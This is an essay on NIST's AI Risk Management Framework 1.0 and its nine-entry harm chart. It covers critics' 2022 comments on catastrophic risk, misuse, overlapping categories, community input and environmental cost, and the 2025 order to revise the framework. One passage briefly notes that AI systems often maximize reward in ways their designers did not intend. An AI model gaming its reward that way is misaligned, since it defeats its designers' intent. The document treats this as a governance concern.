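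Figure 1 avoids this problem because it covers potential harm. An election office or a chatbot company can use it to identify the risk before anyone votes. They can't tell from it whether 59 lost votes would harm society as well as 59 individuals. The lost votes would not change the result of a race decided by thousands, but voters might still lose trust in the process.

### Brevity, detail and consistent coding

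The main advantage of Figure 1 is that it's short. A small company can discuss nine entries in one meeting, but could hardly do so with 1,600 risks from a database. The figure also lists harms to people and ecosystems beside the organization's own losses, so a manager concerned about lawsuits sees those harms too. SP 800-30 also includes harms beyond the organization, but two of its five groups concern the organization itself, and none covers the environment.

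The other schemes help more with later decisions. If a company knows that the wrong voting answers came from an AI failure and not from an attack, it can focus on better sources and testing. A severity scale helps it choose between that work and other repairs. To find out whether errors are becoming more common, it also needs to consistently apply written rules for what counts as an error. An organization could get most of these benefits by keeping Figure 1's columns and adding fields for cause, severity and whether the harm has occurred.

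Detailed rules don't guarantee that people will apply them consistently. Shelby and colleagues had two researchers chart their sources independently and discussed disagreements as a team. This helped shape the taxonomy, but it didn't test whether outsiders would apply it the same way. No study seems to have measured agreement between people using Figure 1.

A fairly simple study could measure how consistently people apply the three categories. Two people could sort the same 100 harms, and researchers could compare how often they agree with how often they would agree by chance. Suppose they agree on 80, and each puts 60 harms under people, 30 under organizations and 10 under ecosystems. They would agree on about 46 by chance (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance agreement, would be (0.80 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46), or about 0.63, where 1 is perfect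 agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The most useful test cases would be harms on the border between society and ecosystems, such as a failure that cuts off credit across a region.

In 2024, the MIT team divided its seven domains into 23 narrower subjects and compared how many of them each of its original 43 documents covered. The average document covered about a third, and the broadest covered 70%. An organization that relies on one list is therefore likely to miss subjects that other researchers consider important. The same measure would be a poor test of Figure 1, however, because several of the 23 subjects are causes or conditions of harm, such as competition between AI developers, and the figure was not meant to list those.

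## What critics find missing and what the revision may change

The framework's chart of harms has nine entries and leaves a lot out. While NIST was drafting the framework in 2022, several organizations wrote to it about what they found missing. Their letters concern the drafts, so some objections apply only partly to version 1.0.

### Severity and catastrophic risk

The *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021), NIST's first outline of the framework, deals with catastrophe more directly than later drafts. It mentions "catastrophic risks to society" in its opening section. It also recommends managing the aggregate risk from unlikely but severe effects and ensuring "the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems", which means getting them to act as people intend. NIST left this passage out of the March 2022 draft.

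Aggregate risk depends on whether AI systems fail independently or together. Suppose 500 organizations each run a system with a 0.1% chance of a disastrous failure per year. Any one of them might accept that risk. But if the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. If all 500 rely on the same model, and it fails everywhere or nowhere, the chance of any failure is only 0.1%, but a failure hits all of them at once. The expected number of failures is 0.5 a year in both cases, so comparing averages would miss the difference.

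Two groups asked NIST to restore the passage. Schuett and Anderljung (2022) wrote *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit research organization in Oxford. They argued that even unlikely catastrophic events deserve attention. Barrett and colleagues worried that general-purpose models could fail in several high-stakes fields at once. Both groups pointed out that SP 800-30, NIST's 2012 guide, already had a rating for catastrophic effects.

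The Berkeley researchers also found a sentence in the March draft confusing. It described some risks as having a low probability in the short term but "a high likelihood for adverse impacts". They suggested "could cause very high adverse impacts if they occur", which separates the probability of an event from the severity of its impacts.

In version 1.0, NIST ranks some harms by severity, but only in the text. It notes that AI risks vary in time frame, likelihood, reach and impact, and that they include the distant, unlikely but severe risks that the concept paper had singled out. Besides its rule about stopping when a risk is catastrophic, NIST gives the highest priority to safety risks that could cause serious injury or death.

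The August draft applied the rule about stopping to systems that present "the highest risk". The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights nonprofit, objected that organizations had no clear way to decide which risks those were. In its comments, the ACLU (2022) cited a study in which researchers used details that look harmless on their own, such as age and state of residence, to identify people who had contributed DNA to supposedly anonymous databases. NIST changed the wording to "unacceptable negative risk levels", but organizations still largely decide for themselves what is unacceptable.

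Ranking the nine entries in Figure 1 by severity wouldn't show how serious a particular harm is, because each entry covers both trivial and very serious harms. An organization would have to rate the particular harms it has identified, as in SP 800-30.

A better reason to change the chart is that it has no obvious place for mass casualties. It mentions physical safety only in the entry for individuals, while its examples for groups and society are discrimination, democratic participation and education. An organization could record a million deaths as a million individual harms, but nothing in the chart would prompt it to consider such an event.

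Barrett and several colleagues also wrote supplementary guidance, *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022), with sections on measuring how well a system's behavior matches its designers' goals, how widely people can apply it, and whether it could improve itself. These are properties of systems rather than kinds of harm, and they are useful because an organization can look for them before it can estimate the likelihood of a particular disaster. A system with many uses can spread one failure further, and a system that improves itself can make its last safety assessment out of date.

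### Misuse

Schuett and Anderljung thought the March draft also paid too little attention to people who use AI to cause harm. They treated misuse and abuse as intentional, unlike accidents, and distinguished the two by whether the person was authorized to use the system. A bank employee who uses the bank's credit model to find people likely to accept a bad loan is misusing it, while an outsider who breaks in and does the same is abusing it. Their own examples were language models that write fake news and drug-discovery software that identifies new toxins. They asked NIST to add "Misuse/Abuse" to its characteristics, alongside safety and privacy.

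NIST did not add it. The March draft had mentioned "unexpected or adversarial use" in its discussion of resilience, and version 1.0 adds the words "or abuse or misuse" in parentheses. In his notes on the March draft, McClean had asked NIST to distinguish clearly between security, the ability to prevent misuse and attack, and resilience, the ability to keep operating after a failure. Version 1.0 distinguishes the two but still mentions misuse under resilience.

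The Generative AI Profile, published in 2024, addresses much of the objection. Its twelve risks include weapons information, disinformation, information security and abusive content, all of which can involve people who intend harm. They cover fake news, and they cover toxins if the software generates new molecules. Schuett and Anderljung had themselves recommended leaving the risks of particular types of model to profiles or the practice guide.

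But the critics wanted misuse in the main framework, which applies to all AI. For example, a stalker can use facial recognition to find out a stranger's name, and the Profile doesn't cover this because the software isn't generating anything. The harm to the victim fits in Figure 1, but an organization that considers only mistakes and malfunctions may never think of the stalker. The organization could ask who might want to cause each harm in the figure. The answer will often be incomplete because, as NIST acknowledges, developers often don't know how others will use their systems.

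Schuett and Anderljung also asked for a guiding principle on alignment, because AI systems often find ways to maximize their reward that their designers didn't intend. Unlike misuse, this can cause harm without any user intending it. NIST's 2026 report on incidents does list "unintended actions" alongside misuse and malfunction.

### Whether the columns overlap

Schuett and Anderljung worried that organizations would read "harm to a system", the third column's earlier name, as damage to the AI system itself. The change to "ecosystem" makes that reading much less likely. They also suggested adding an example, the systemic risks of foundation models (large models that developers adapt for many uses), but NIST didn't include it.

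The new name doesn't settle whether the columns overlap. The analysis that follows is an interpretation of the chart, not a published criticism.

One event can cause harm in several columns, as in the lending example, but the same loss should not be counted twice. Suppose a faulty forecasting program leaves 40 shops without stock, and each loses $50,000. An analyst could record $2 million under organizations and another $2 million under ecosystems as a supply chain disruption, for a total of $4 million, twice what the shops lost. A supply chain has no money of its own, so any financial loss belongs to the people and firms that depend on it. The ecosystem column should contain only what the other two leave out, such as a period when the region had no spare stock to cope with another shock.

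The third column combines networks that matter because people use them with a planet that may also matter for its own sake. A polluted river harms the people who drink from it, but many people would count the dead fish as a loss even if nobody lived nearby.

Finance and nature still have enough in common to share a column in a first discussion, because many people depend on both and the damage can appear far from the organization that caused it. But they need separate measurements. No one can learn from a count of emissions that most lenders use the same model, or from a test of the banking system how much water a data center uses.

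### Affected communities and the organization's own losses

The ACLU's main concern was who makes the decisions. The August draft gave end users and affected people a "consultative" role, but the ACLU wanted NIST to treat affected communities as key decision-makers. It also wanted people to be able to opt out without penalty, correct inaccurate information and contest decisions. Schuett and Anderljung made a smaller, related proposal that organizations setting priorities should consider "optionality", the extent to which a person can choose not to be subject to an AI system. NIST did not add optionality to the criteria in Manage 1.2.

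In version 1.0, affected communities belong to a separate audience that "informs" the organizations building and using AI. NIST says this audience can also designate technical, legal and ethical boundaries. Because the framework is voluntary, a boundary set by a community binds an organization only if the organization accepts it or the law requires it.

The ACLU also objected to treating "society" as if it had one set of interests. An example elsewhere in its comments fits this objection, although the ACLU used it to show how choices about where to deploy AI can reinforce a biased system. Many police departments adopted software to predict violent crime and petty theft, which led to overpolicing of poor, Black and Brown neighborhoods. They did not use the same approach for white-collar crime.

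Such software can also seem to confirm its own predictions. Suppose two neighborhoods have the same amount of crime, but police have made twice as many arrests in one of them. If the software assigns patrols in proportion to past arrests, that neighborhood gets twice the patrols, and if arrests rise with patrols, it will again have twice the arrests. Figure 1 partly addresses the ACLU's objection by listing harm to groups separately from harm to society. It doesn't cover who benefits, though, so an organization would have to record separately that one neighborhood bears the harm while others may gain.

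Listing an organization's losses beside harm to people also raises a concern about incentives. The ACLU thought it unrealistic to expect companies that follow a voluntary framework to give up profit from a tool they have already paid for. NIST partly concedes this in version 1.0, saying that using the framework alone will not "provide the appropriate incentives".

An organization can end up measuring its own costs instead of harm to people. The ACLU described a medical system that used the past cost of care to decide which patients were sickest. Less money had gone to Black patients because of racist patterns in how the health system allocated resources, so the medical system underestimated how much care they needed.

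In other cases the two columns support the same decision. Another ACLU example is software that looks for fraud in public benefits. A government could spend millions building it, and more on auditing it and paying people whose benefits it wrongly denied. Not using the software might then be cheaper, even if the government paid out more in benefits. But this comparison includes the harm to those people only if they get their money back, and it leaves out the months they went without it.

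The danger comes when an organization ranks every harm by its own costs, as the lender could. The layout itself doesn't cause these problems, because even with a separate chart for each column, a busy manager could read only the one about the company.

### Environmental harm as a known cost

McClean wanted NIST to treat energy use and mining as known harms, not potential risks. Version 1.0 still lists the energy and environmental effects of heavy computing as a risk that AI shares with other software.

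The same model's emissions can include both a known harm and a risk. Suppose a company expects its model to use 2,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a year, and generating each kilowatt-hour emits 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide. The planned emissions are 800 tonnes a year, which is a known harm. If customers use the model three times as much as expected and energy use rises in proportion, emissions reach 2,400 tonnes. The additional 1,600 tonnes are a risk because nobody knows in advance whether customers will use the model that much.

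The company can manage the uncertain part of the emissions by monitoring demand and limiting use. For the known part, it has to use less energy, find a cleaner supply or decide that the product isn't worth the emissions. It should make that decision before training, since it can't recover the electricity afterwards. The decision would fit under Manage in NIST's 2021 concept paper, which proposed a cost-benefit analysis that included whether to build the system at all.

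In the March draft, NIST told readers to use existing guidance for issues that aren't specific to AI. If energy counts as a shared risk, a company following that advice might leave it to a sustainability team that has no say in which models the company trains.

Some harm to people is also already known. The ACLU and the Berkeley researchers asked NIST to recognize the workers who label training data, and the ACLU said these workers often face low wages and exploitative conditions. They fit the entry for individuals in Figure 1, but an organization would miss them if it considered only what its finished system might do.

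### The 2025 order and its possible effects

According to NIST's *Executive Summary*, the web edition of the framework's opening summary, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 directed NIST to revise version 1.0 and eliminate references to "misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". None of the 2022 letters requested these deletions.

Deleting only the words themselves would change little in the framework's opening chapters. The executive summary and the chapters on framing risk and audience don't mention "misinformation" or "climate change," but they do mention "diversity" and "equity." For instance, NIST recommends teams with diverse backgrounds and lists equity among the values that society has to balance. None of the terms appears in Figure 1. In the four functions, the clearest match is Govern 3, which asks organizations to prioritize workforce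 diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility.

NIST could also interpret the order more broadly and remove related ideas. The right-hand column below shows what that could affect, not what NIST has announced.

| Part of version 1.0 | Literal deletion | Broader deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 3 and the advice on diverse teams | NIST removes or rewords them | NIST removes them |
| Figure 1: discrimination against part of the population | Stays | Could go, as related to equity |
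| Figure 1: democratic participation | Stays | Could go, as related to misinformation |
| Figure 1: natural resources, the environment and the planet | Stays | Could go, as related to climate change |

If NIST removed all three of those entries from Figure 1, the organization's own losses would be three of the remaining six entries, up from three of nine, and the people column would have only the entry for individuals. NIST could instead make smaller changes, such as removing the example of discrimination from the entry for groups, or keeping only access to education in the entry for society.

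Even a broad deletion wouldn't make these harms acceptable. Lenders would still have to obey laws against discrimination, and NIST's definition of harm would still cover groups, society and the environment unless NIST changed that too. But people use the chart as a reminder of harms they might otherwise miss, and a shorter chart would be less useful for that.

The Action Plan presents the change as protecting free speech. Supporters can argue that "misinformation" has no neutral definition, and that a government framework using the word could push companies to suppress lawful opinions. They could also use McClean's distinction to argue that known environmental harms don't belong in a chart of risks, although McClean wanted NIST to mention them.

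NIST itself gave a reason to keep the material on diversity when it said in version 1.0 that diverse teams share their ideas and assumptions more openly, which creates opportunities to find problems and new risks. The ACLU's comments, though older than the order, add a reason to keep the entry on discrimination. The ACLU said that models trained on data from before the COVID-19 pandemic could fail when people's work and shopping habits changed. Those errors could affect one part of the population more than others, and a company that checks only average performance might not notice.

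The free speech argument is also weaker for some false statements than for others. People can disagree about whether a political claim is misleading, but anyone can check a voting deadline against the official date. The Action Plan itself reflects some concern about false content, since it includes a request that NIST consider turning its program for evaluating deepfakes into a formal guideline. NIST's slides from March 2026 list this request next to the order to revise the framework (NIST, 2026).

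Critics also object to the process. In the March 2022 draft, NIST said it wanted to update the framework openly, with all stakeholders able to contribute, but the order specifies the deletions before any such consultation.

NIST's website still described the revision as in progress in August 2026, and no new version appears to have come out by early December. In autumn 2026, NIST also began using "super intelligence" for AI in new documents, after a September executive order described in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

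The version number will indicate roughly how much has changed, since NIST would number a minor revision 1.1 and a major one 2.0. NIST also promised a table describing every change, so readers can easily check whether Figure 1 was revised. Separately from the order, NIST expects to hold a formal review with input from the AI community by 2028. Schuett and Anderljung had suggested a review every two years.
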